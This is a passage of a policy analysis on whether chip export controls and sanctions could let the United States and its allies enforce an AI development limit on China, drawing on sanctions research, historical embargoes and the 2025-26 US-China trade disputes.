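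All these figures measure arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. Running a model often depends more on memory bandwidth, where Huawei does better. Huawei's top chip and Nvidia's B300 provide about the same bandwidth per dollar at the prices Epoch AI assumes ($20,000 and $40,000). But Huawei can't make nearly enough of its chips. If it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would ship about 3 percent as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia in 2028.

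### What a sevenfold lead in compute buys

Wang estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. Sceptics of the controls can reasonably call this a small lead given seven times the compute. Chinese developers have also found ways to get by with less compute. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee, described models that use only a small share of their parameters for each piece of text. He also described DeepSeek's method of handling long documents with less compute, which other Chinese companies have adopted.

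Better algorithms alone do not explain such a short delay. If the compute requirement falls by two thirds each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute would need about 21 months to match the leader's current model. Even if the requirement fell to a sixth of its level each year, the developer would need 13 months.

Imitation is probably another part of the explanation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that three American sources kept Chinese companies close to the frontier: smuggled chips, rented chips, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies use to train their own. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, so the national ratio overstates the difference between individual training runs.

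Supporters of the controls can add that Chinese companies trained many of their models on American chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The short delay is therefore weak evidence that China could keep up without American chips, and better evidence that the controls had not yet cut China off from them.

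Comparing the best models also leaves out other uses of compute, such as serving more users and running more experiments. Compute therefore probably matters more in a race between the two countries than the gap of six to nine months suggests.

To break an agreement with a cap, however, China would need only enough compute to exceed the cap. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate includes a dedicated training cluster equal to about 128,000 H100s, less than 5 percent of China's total. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, that cluster would pass 10^24 operations in a little over two hours and reach 10^27, the hypothetical danger point used earlier, in about three months.

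A wider gap wouldn't change this, since China's total computing power can grow even as its share shrinks. Suppose the United States has 17 million H100-equivalents now and ten times as many in 2030. At Rhodium Group's widest US-to-China ratio, 17 to 1, China would then have 10 million, more than three times what it has today.

### Whether the controls speed up self-reliance

China was trying to make its own chips well before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and in 2015 its *Made in China 2025* plan set ambitious targets for replacing imports. The memory makers CXMT and Yangtze Memory were founded in 2016, and Huawei launched its first Ascend AI chip for data centres in 2018. But progress was slow. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made only about 16 percent of the chips the country used in 2020.

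China wanted chip independence before the AI chip controls of 2022, but it was already under American pressure by then. The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, then cut it off from TSMC and placed restrictions on SMIC in 2020. The evidence from before 2022 therefore can't show how hard China would have tried if it had felt secure about its supply.

Chinese production grew much faster afterwards. In 2024 the government created a third chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. Huawei made about 200,000 AI chips that year, according to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says the spread of Chinese chips "seemingly accelerated" as the controls tightened, with developers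 adapting more models to run on them.

The controls probably sped up the search for substitutes. Before them, a Chinese company could buy better chips from Nvidia and had little reason to put up with Huawei's software. Now its engineers have to find and fix faults in that software, which helps Huawei improve. But demand for AI chips was rising everywhere, so Huawei would probably have sold more chips without the controls too.

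The controls also restrict what China can make. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. If Huawei had been free to buy these parts, it could have made more and better chips, though it would have been less self-reliant. The controls may therefore have increased the share of chips that China makes for itself while leaving it with less compute overall.

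Selling China more Nvidia chips now would not necessarily slow Huawei down. China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Huawei still greatly increased production the next year. The H20 ban in April 2025 may have added to that growth, but a memory shortage now limits Huawei's production. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, extra Nvidia sales would take little business from it. The Institute for Progress likewise expects such sales to add to China's compute and do little to slow its drive for chip independence. Over a longer period, larger sales could reduce private investment in Chinese chips, but the state would probably keep funding them.

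### How long the leverage could last

The evidence suggests that chip suppliers will have strong leverage over China for about two years, until the end of 2028, and perhaps weaker leverage for two more. Until then, China seems unlikely to make enough high-bandwidth memory to replace what it could buy, rent or smuggle. By 2030, its production could be anywhere between a small fraction of what it wants and enough to make a cut-off bearable. Control over the most advanced lithography machines may last into the early 2030s, but withholding them takes effect slowly.

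If the November rule works, China will lose much of its rented computing capacity in 2027, leaving the United States little to cut off after a later breach. Under Rhodium Group's transactional policy, China would keep renting, and suppliers could still cut off a large part of its compute in 2030.

A Chinese breakthrough in high-bandwidth memory would shorten the period most, because memory is now the tightest constraint. A working extreme-ultraviolet machine by 2028 would also shorten it, though a factory would need more time to use the machine for volume production. Huawei plans to stack layers of processors vertically from 2030, which could give it denser chips without better lithography. Large sales of the B30A, or continued smuggling on the scale that Nanos and colleagues describe, would let China stockpile chips before any cut-off.

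Tighter controls on memory and the tools for making it would probably lengthen the period more than another limit on finished chips. Continued progress at Nvidia would also help. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, up from about 7 times, so Huawei would need many more chips just to keep its present share.

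## Does economic pressure change what a major power does?

Control of the chip supply can enforce an AI agreement only if the threat of losing chips changes what a government does. Governments have imposed economic sanctions hundreds of times in the past century, mostly on countries much weaker than China or the United States, and most of the targets did not give in.

### How often sanctions succeed

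The standard count of sanctions' successes is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target met the demand and on how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the product of the two scores was at least 9. In the 1990 edition, sanctions succeeded in 34 percent of all cases but only 24 percent of those after 1973, according to Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*. The 2007 edition covered 204 cases, and the success rate was again 34 percent, though it depended heavily on what the sender wanted.

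| What the sender wanted | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 43 | 51 percent |
| A change of government or democratic reform | 80 | 31 percent |
| A weaker military | 29 | 31 percent |
| Another major change of policy | 33 | 30 percent |
| An end to a military adventure | 19 | 21 percent |

Accepting an AI limit would be a modest change for a country with no frontier AI companies, but a major change with military consequences for China or the United States. The lower rates are therefore more relevant for those two countries.

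Even those rates are probably too optimistic for a major power. In the 1990 edition's successful cases, the sender's economy was on average 187 times as large as the target's, whereas the American economy is about 1.6 times as large as China's. Successful sanctions cost the target an average of 2.4 percent of its national income, compared with 1 percent for failures. The 10 percent worldwide tariff considered earlier would cost China about 2 percent of GDP, which is close to the average for successful sanctions, but the targets in those cases were mostly small countries.

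Robert Pape thought even 34 percent was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 cases that Hufbauer and colleagues had called successes and accepted only five, less than 5 percent of all the cases they had studied. He concluded that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, that the target had not conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were unclear. Elliott replied that sanctions can contribute to a success without being enough to produce it alone. Both points are fair, but Pape's count is more relevant to an agreement with no threat of force behind it, because sanctions would have to work alone.

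Drezner cites six statistical studies of whether military threats or military superiority make sanctions more successful. None found that either did so significantly, though Pape's recount might suggest that sanctions work better with a military threat behind them.

### Threats that leave no sanction to count

In 1975 South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for nuclear weapons. The United States threatened to withhold financing for a South Korean power reactor, and South Korea cancelled the purchase. Because the threat worked, the United States imposed no sanctions for researchers to find. This is one of only five cases in the 1990 data that ended at the threat stage, and Hufbauer and colleagues rated four of the five as complete successes.

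Drezner argues that studies of imposed sanctions miss many successes, because a target that believes the threat and would rather concede than suffer the sanctions should concede before they begin. Suppose governments threaten sanctions in 100 disputes and the target gives in to the threat in 50. The governments impose sanctions in the other 50 and succeed in 15. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 30 percent, although economic pressure worked in 65 of the 100 disputes.

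Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, present a dataset of 1,412 cases that includes threats. In 567 cases, the sender never imposed sanctions. The United States was the main sender in about 48 percent of the cases and also the most frequent target. Morgan (2025), in *Sanction threats*, concludes that sanctions look much more useful once researchers count threats. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, which studied the same data, found that threats worked much better when the sanctions would cost the target more.

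The New York Times (2022) reported that a separate project, the Global Sanctions Data Base, counted only imposed sanctions and found that governments completely achieved 35 percent of their aims. This is close to Hufbauer's figure, though two of the project's researchers warned that judging success involves interpretation.

The success of threats is encouraging for an AI agreement, but threats may work less well over AI than in the disputes studied so far. Almost half the cases in Morgan and colleagues' data are purely trade disputes, and Drezner's evidence comes from American threats over trade barriers, labour standards and the environment. A government can give way on fishing nets without becoming weaker in the next dispute. In Drezner's theory, a target that expects more conflict with the sender resists harder, because a concession now would weaken its position later. China and the United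 States both expect more conflict, and giving up a powerful AI model could weaken either of them for years.

Governments also seldom demand that a major power give up something vital, because they expect it to refuse. The data therefore contain few cases like an AI agreement between China and the United States, and the overall success rate would be lower if governments had made such demands more often.

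### Changing a policy, slowing a capability and deterring a breach

Most of these statistics measure whether sanctions made a government change its policy, although an enforcer may have a different aim. American chip controls have not persuaded China to abandon frontier AI, but they have probably reduced the computing power it can use. The controls would count as a failure if the aim was to change China's policy, and as a partial success if it was to slow China down.

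An AI agreement depends mainly on deterrence, because a violator that later promises to stop can still keep the forbidden model. But successful deterrence leaves very little evidence, since a government that decides against cheating rarely announces that it considered it.

Some of the best evidence comes from nuclear weapons. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller studied what happened after American laws of the 1970s threatened to cut off aid to states that sought nuclear weapons. States that depended heavily on the United States mostly stopped launching weapons programmes. The states that still launched them, such as Iran and North Korea, had few economic ties with the United States to lose. This fits the idea that a known penalty deters dependent states. It also explains why sanctions so often fail once imposed, since the remaining violators are the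 states least vulnerable to them.

China trades far more with the United States than North Korea did, so it has more to lose from economic penalties. But it is trying to become less dependent in the areas where they would hurt most.

### Four strong targets

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile froze Japan's assets. American officials then refused to release money for oil, which turned the freeze into an almost complete embargo. Historians disagree about whether President Roosevelt intended this. Japan had bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States and had enough in storage for roughly two years. In November the United States asked Japan to withdraw from China as well as Indochina. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and went on to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

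The embargo threatened Japan's military capability so severely that its leaders decided to fight before the oil ran out. They had already planned to expand, so the embargo may have affected the timing more than the aim. A chip cut-off would create less urgency, because a country burns its oil but can keep using its chips for years. Seizing Taiwan's chip factories would also bring China much less than the oilfields brought Japan, because the factories depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers. But China could still gain from a war that destroyed the factories, because American companies rely on them more than Chinese ones do.

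**The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982.** After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to stop supporting the crackdown, and feared that Europe would come to depend on Soviet gas. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American designs. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy opposed the extension, and their companies kept delivering turbines. Reagan lifted the ban in November, and the pipeline was carrying gas west by 1984. Poland ended martial law in 1983 but made many of its restrictions permanent.

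Like the pipeline sanctions, American chip controls cover foreign products made with American technology. They are much more likely to slow the target, because European firms could build the Soviet Union's turbines, but no other company can yet make a substitute for ASML's most advanced machines. The Soviet Union never faced a cut-off that every supplier enforced, so the pipeline case does not show how a target would respond to one.

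Nuclear suppliers restricted trade with India from its first nuclear test in 1974 until 2008. India had planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but under these restrictions it had less than 3,000. Yet a bomb needs far less uranium than a power station, and India tested five more devices in 1998. A chip cut-off has the same weakness, because a forbidden training run needs only a small part of a major power's compute.

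The United States responded to the 1998 tests by cutting aid and opposing international loans, but it eased the sanctions within months and lifted most of them in September 2001, when it wanted help in Afghanistan. The 2008 exemption gave India access to foreign fuel and reactors. India could lose that access if it tested again, because American law would normally end nuclear cooperation. India has not tested since the exemption, but it had already declared a moratorium in 1998, so this is at best weak evidence that the risk of losing trade deters testing.

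Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies threatened severe sanctions, which Vice President Harris said were meant as a deterrent. After Russia invaded anyway, the allies froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut major Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system and restricted exports of chips and other technology. They wanted Russia to end the war, but it was still fighting nearly four years later. Its economy shrank by between 1 and 2 percent in 2022, then grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years, helped by military spending.

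The export controls slowed Russia less than their designers had hoped. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by the Kyiv School of Economics and the Yermak-McFaul working group, found that Russian imports of goods useful on the battlefield were only 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Much of the supply came through China and Hong Kong. AI chips should be easier to control than the cheap, common chips in Russian missiles, and China has no larger friendly supplier to replace what it loses. A chip cut-off would therefore probably be harder for China to evade than the export controls were for Russia.

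Russia is more useful as evidence on deterrence. A month after the invasion, its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that nobody could have predicted the freezing of Russia's reserves, perhaps the most severe measure. A penalty cannot deter a state that doesn't expect it. Russia might well have invaded even if it had known, but the parties to an AI agreement could make the penalties known in advance by writing them into the agreement.

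### The trade war of 2025

The United States and China put economic pressure on each other throughout 2025, mainly over trade, fentanyl and export controls. The dispute shows how each behaves when the other can shut down some of its factories, though it does not directly test whether such pressure could enforce a limit on AI.

The exchange started before President Trump returned to office. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. The ban was widely seen as a reply to new American chip controls, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Trump imposed new tariffs of 20 percent on Chinese goods in February and March 2025, then raised them to 145 percent in April. China matched most of the increase with tariffs of 125 percent. It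 also began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and magnets made with them.

China's restrictions on magnet exports were the more effective measure. China makes about 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which factories elsewhere need for car motors and many other products. In May its magnet exports were 74 percent lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant for a week. By then the two governments had met in Geneva and agreed to reduce their new tariffs to 30 and 10 percent for 90 days.

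When magnets remained scarce, the United States restricted sales to China of chip-design software, aircraft parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. The two sides settled this dispute in London in June. In July the United States lifted the software restrictions and decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 decision was part of the deal over magnets. China had therefore used its control on magnet exports to loosen a U.S. control on chip exports.

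A second round began in the autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. Ten days later China announced that some foreign-made products containing even small amounts of its rare earths would need a Chinese licence. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 percent from 1 November.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to freeze most of these measures for a year. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) sets out the terms. China would suspend its October export controls and its retaliatory tariffs, drop its investigations of American chip companies, act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl and buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year. The United States would cut its fentanyl tariff by 10 percentage points,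 keep its higher tariffs on hold and suspend the rule on half-owned companies. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, from the law firm Wiley, says the United States agreed to suspend that rule in return for China delaying its October controls.

China kept its system of controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, although the White House said the deal would effectively eliminate them. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Alaska Native News, notes that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users remain. China can therefore apply pressure again without passing new laws.

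### The bargaining around the Shenzhen summit

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down most of the tariffs that Trump had imposed in 2025, according to ABC News' *China and other U.S. trading partners hit back* (2026). The administration began rebuilding them under other laws. If an AI treaty relied on American tariffs, courts could strike those down too unless Congress had clearly authorised them.

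The truce held despite American complaints. ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that in September the United States was still pressing China over supplies of rare-earth magnets. Bessent said that China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm products. The two governments extended the truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), and agreed to work on reducing tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods. China carried out its side of the extension on 9 November, keeping a 24 percent tariff on American goods suspended and leaving a 10 percent tariff in force, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

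The American rule of 16 November on rented chips was a harder test, because China's suspension of its mineral bans was due to end eleven days later. The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

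On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the mineral bans until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The United States had not withdrawn the chip rule, and the first accounts of the Shenzhen meeting did not give a starting date for the tariff cuts, according to China Money Network.

The day after China's announcement, the United States proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess factory capacity. ABC News reported that the rate could double if the United States decided that China was not engaging adequately. The proposal left out the products that the two governments had chosen for tariff cuts, which suggests that the United States wanted to protect that part of the deal. China responded by urging the United States to carry out the cuts soon, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes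 U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026).

At the start of December, the truce was still in force and the two governments were negotiating another extension. They face several deadlines close together.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| Trade truce | In force, with talks on an extension | Expires 10 January 2027 |
| China's mineral bans on the United States | Suspended | Suspension ends 27 January 2027 |
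| American rule on rented chips | In force | Existing services need a licence by 17 February 2027 |
| American tariff over excess capacity | Proposed | Likely to start early in 2027 |

The order of the dates gives China useful options. It will know whether the truce has survived before it decides about the minerals, and it can decide before the chip rule takes full effect.

### Restraint, or an enforcer that can't enforce?

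The exchange supports the optimistic view that mutual dependence restrains states. Each country found that it could hurt the other badly, and both retreated from measures that would have stopped most of their trade. One contributor to ChinaFile's discussion warned that reducing this dependence could remove an important restraint on war. Two states that need each other's chips and minerals might also hesitate to break an AI agreement.

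Another reading is that China used its minerals to weaken US export controls. Another contributor argued in September 2025 that fear of losing rare earths was already making the Trump administration less willing to expand its chip controls. Six weeks later, the United States suspended its rule on half-owned companies, which fits that argument well. If China can make the United States suspend an export control in a trade dispute, it might do the same when the United States tries to punish a breach of an AI agreement.

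The two readings are compatible, because the same dependence that discourages a breach also discourages punishing it. Mutual dependence probably protects a secret violator more than it restrains one. The violator can break an AI limit and hope nobody notices, while the enforcer has to make the first open move by imposing a penalty and accept immediate retaliation.

The record since Busan is a little more favourable to the enforcer. The United States imposed the rule on rented chips even though China could have restored its mineral bans within days. China threatened to retaliate but chose to wait. China Money Network quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought that China badly needed to stop further American export controls and saw its relationship with Trump as the best way to do so. After two and a half weeks, it is too early to tell whether China held back because it feared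 escalation too, or only because it was saving its response for the talks in December and January.

Each side's pressure was good at undoing the other's newest measures, such as the April tariffs, the software restrictions and the October mineral controls, but it did much less to older policies. The United States kept the core of its 2022 chip controls, although it approved sales of some weaker chips, and China kept its industrial policy and its licensing system. Governments seem to find it easier to abandon a measure they have just announced than one that companies and officials have already adapted to.

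This affects how negotiators would design an AI penalty. If suppliers sold chips freely until a breach, cutting them off would be a new measure, and the violator could halt mineral exports and offer to resume them in exchange for its removal. If chips required a licence that lapsed unless inspectors kept confirming compliance, the enforcer would not have to announce a new measure. The violator could still retaliate, but it would be trying to change an established policy that it had accepted in the agreement.

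### How much pain an enforcer would accept

The American retreat in 2025 does not prove that the United States would retreat over AI. That dispute was over trade balances and fentanyl, and a week without production at a car factory was a large loss to accept for those aims. A government that believed a Chinese model threatened its survival would accept much larger losses. But China would also accept larger losses to keep such a model, so higher stakes do not clearly favour the enforcer.

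China may be able to apply economic pressure faster than the United States. Its magnet restrictions were stopping foreign production lines within about seven weeks. In the earlier example, a state that imported half its new chips would lose 17 percent of its computing power after a six-month cut-off. If the United States stopped chip sales and China stopped magnet sales on the same day, American factories would probably be in trouble first. Withdrawing rented compute would take effect faster than either, as long as China still rented enough of it.

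An enforcer can prepare for this by stockpiling minerals and finding other suppliers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department invested in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and agreed to support a large magnet factory due to open in 2028. Japan began a similar effort after China restricted rare-earth supplies to it in 2010, and cut the Chinese share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent in about a decade. That progress also shows how long diversification takes when the cheaper supplier is still willing to sell.

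Suppliers have their strongest hold on China's computing power until about the end of 2028, but the United States is likely to remain vulnerable to Chinese restrictions on minerals for most of that period. This makes it harder to use chips to enforce an agreement with China. Stockpiles could reduce the vulnerability sooner. Magnets store well and factories use a known number each month, so a reserve covering a year of essential needs would let the United States maintain a chip cut-off for much longer than it could have in 2025.

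## Will the enforcing states hold together and keep their own word?

Even with a year's supply of magnets stockpiled, the United States could not maintain a chip cut-off alone. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies make much of what China would lose, so their governments would have to keep blocking sales to a large customer, possibly for years. For the cut-off to persuade China to comply, China would also have to believe that sales would resume if it did.

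### Leaving the punishment to others

Suppose four countries supply a violator. Each loses 6 by refusing to sell, but each refusal makes the violator more likely to comply, which is worth 2 to each of the four. If all four refuse, each gains 8 and loses 6, for a net gain of 2. But a country that keeps selling while the other three refuse gains 6 and loses nothing. Whatever the others do, refusing leaves a country 4 worse off than selling, so someone has to compensate it by at least 4 or threaten it with a loss of that size.

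The problem is smaller when no other supplier can take the order. Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so the Dutch government can deny them to China by itself. But three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and if two refuse to sell, the customer can go to the third. In April 2023, when China was considering banning Micron's memory chips, the Financial Times reported that American officials had asked South Korea not to let Samsung and SK Hynix replace Micron's sales if the ban went ahead. China restricted Micron the next month, and a South Korean vice minister said the companies would decide for themselves.

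In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin examined 99 sanctions cases and found that other states cooperated more when the leading state accepted visible costs itself and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. An AI agreement could supply the institution, but only the United States can decide what costs it accepts. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) argues that the United States should also compensate allies, because the chip controls cost some of them far more than others.

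### What the chokepoint partners have done

| Partner | What its firms control | Where it followed Washington | Where it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The most advanced lithography machines | Licensing since 2019, widened several times from 2023 | Servicing of machines in China; the MATCH Act |
| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals, wafer-coating machines and other tools | Licensing of 23 types of equipment since 2023 | Resisted pressure in 2024 to restrict servicing |
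| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Its firms comply with the American memory ban | Has mostly left restrictions to American law |
| Taiwan | Almost all advanced logic chips | TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020; Taiwan restricted exports to Huawei and SMIC in 2025 | Refused in 2025 to move half its chip production to the United States |

These governments have mostly followed Washington, but slowly. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools in October 2022, but Japan's controls didn't take effect until July 2023, and the Dutch controls until that September. Chinese factories bought machines in the meantime. An AI agreement could avoid most of that delay if every supplier passed the necessary laws before the agreement took effect.

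China can also punish an ally for cooperating. Park writes that the 2023 controls were controversial in Tokyo, where some officials and executives feared provoking China and losing customers there. A year later, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe retaliation if it went further, and that Toyota was worried about its supply of minerals. In a separate dispute, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, in September 2025. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory within days, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

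Much of the coalition's discipline comes from American law, which covers many foreign products made with American technology. The November 2026 rule kept that worldwide reach for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster. The Dutch government cooperates but wants to make its own decisions. In 2024 it took over the licensing of two ASML tools that the United States had been regulating on its own, Reuters reported in *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024).

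In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* reports that the bill would let the United States limit ASML's sales and servicing of its older deep-ultraviolet machines in China. Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* reports that Sjoerdsma called "cooperation by force" undesirable. American pressure can probably keep the Netherlands compliant for a few years, but it also gives European toolmakers a reason to design machines without American parts.

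### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the supply chains behind AI, in December 2025. It signed the founding declaration with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The text, which appears in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, is mostly a statement of intentions. The signatories "understand the importance of coordinating" how they enforce their own technology controls, and intend to take complementary actions "as appropriate". The declaration has no list of restricted goods, no voting rule and no penalty for a member that keeps selling.

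The Netherlands signed the Pax Silica declaration on 24 June 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature a day later. That week nearly three dozen countries also signed a separate Pax Silica declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Those governments would have to change course considerably to enforce a limit on AI development.

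A smaller group went further on 15 November. The United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Britain, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, which describes the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect. It also proposes five working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). None of these subjects is a limit on AI. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which have the strongest chokepoints, did not sign.

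Washington has said it intends to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the State Department had spent. The fund is meant for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure, so it could eventually make members less vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, but it would not compensate ASML for a lost order.

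### What kept CoCom together

The closest precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its West European allies set up in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty and met in Paris, largely in secret. Its members, eventually 17, agreed on common lists of restricted goods. Any member could block another's request for an exception, but each enforced the lists under its own law.

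The members first disagreed over China. During the Korean War they began to restrict trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. Britain abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957, four years after the fighting stopped, and most of the others followed despite American objections. In the 1970s the United States came to request more exceptions than any other member, which made the others' requests harder to refuse. The United States tightened its own policy after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

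CoCom also missed serious violations. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines and control equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The other members found out only after an employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale. In 1988 the US Congress itself punished the two companies by restricting their access to the American market.

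The committee closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives members no veto over each other's exports. Its members include Russia, whose objections have held up changes to the control lists since 2022.

CoCom lasted more than 40 years, longer than most proposed AI limits would need to. Its members feared a Soviet attack and sold little to the Soviet bloc. By contrast, Chinese customers account for nearly 30 percent of ASML's sales, according to Bauerle Danzman, so a similar coalition against China would be more expensive to maintain. Pax Silica also lacks the common list and the veto that helped CoCom hold its members to the rules.

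One late CoCom decision is an encouraging precedent for conditional chip access. In 1992 the members took Hungary off the list of restricted destinations after it adopted controls to stop Western technology from reaching other countries, giving it the access it was promised. But Hungary was leaving the Soviet camp anyway and wanted to join the West.

### The promise inside the threat

Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if it implies a promise, called assurance, not to shoot if he stops. In the earlier example, China valued racing at 10 with American chips and 6 without them, and keeping a limit at 8 with them and 4 without. It kept the limit because it was certain how the United States would respond.

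Now suppose it is uncertain. Let q be the chance, as China sees it, that it loses the chips if it races, and p the chance that it gets them if it keeps the limit. Racing is worth 10 − 4q and restraint is worth 4 + 4p, so restraint pays at least as well when

p + q ≥ 1.5.

If China is sure of the penalty, it needs to see at least a 50 percent chance of relief. If it thinks the penalty is 70 percent likely, it needs at least an 80 percent chance of relief. If it thinks the penalty is less than 50 percent likely, even certain relief is not enough.

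Raising p and q together is difficult because steps that make a threat more believable can make the promise to withhold punishment less believable. Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). A law that forces the president to cut off chips after a breach would raise q, but it would lower p if it also made the cut-off hard to lift.

The United States has kept or restored economic penalties despite evidence that the other state was complying. In 1974 Congress denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms because the Soviets restricted Jewish emigration. Congress did not lift this trade restriction for Russia until 2012, about two decades after Russia began allowing free emigration. In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran and restored sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran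 was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed those limits a year later.

### Four American decisions on chips

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. It reversed the decision in July and in August claimed 15 percent of the revenue, after President Trump had first asked for 20 percent. Trump called the H20 an old chip, and officials defended the sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology.

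This probably lowered q, since the United States had dropped a security control within three months and then charged the seller for permission to sell. The reversal did show that a president can lift a chip control quickly, which matters for p, but China had traded magnets for it and promised nothing about AI.

The H200 decision of December 2025 repeated the pattern with a much better chip and a 25 percent share. Trump said the sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, that only approved customers could buy, and that Nvidia's newest chips would remain off limits. On the same day, the Justice Department announced a case against people accused of smuggling H100s and H200s to China. An outsider could reasonably wonder whether the American government thought the H200 was dangerous.

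Allies also complained that Washington was asking them to coordinate export controls while it took a cut of sales to China. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security summed this up as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington" in an article published by CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. In Martin's terms, the leading state was earning revenue where it should have been accepting a cost. Bauerle Danzman doubts that the Dutch or the Japanese will keep giving up Chinese customers for a policy that Washington itself undermines.

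The switch to case-by-case licensing in January 2026 could in principle let officials enforce a safety condition by approving or refusing each sale according to China's conduct. But Bauerle Danzman thinks the switch turned every export into a negotiation that favours companies with political access. Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025.

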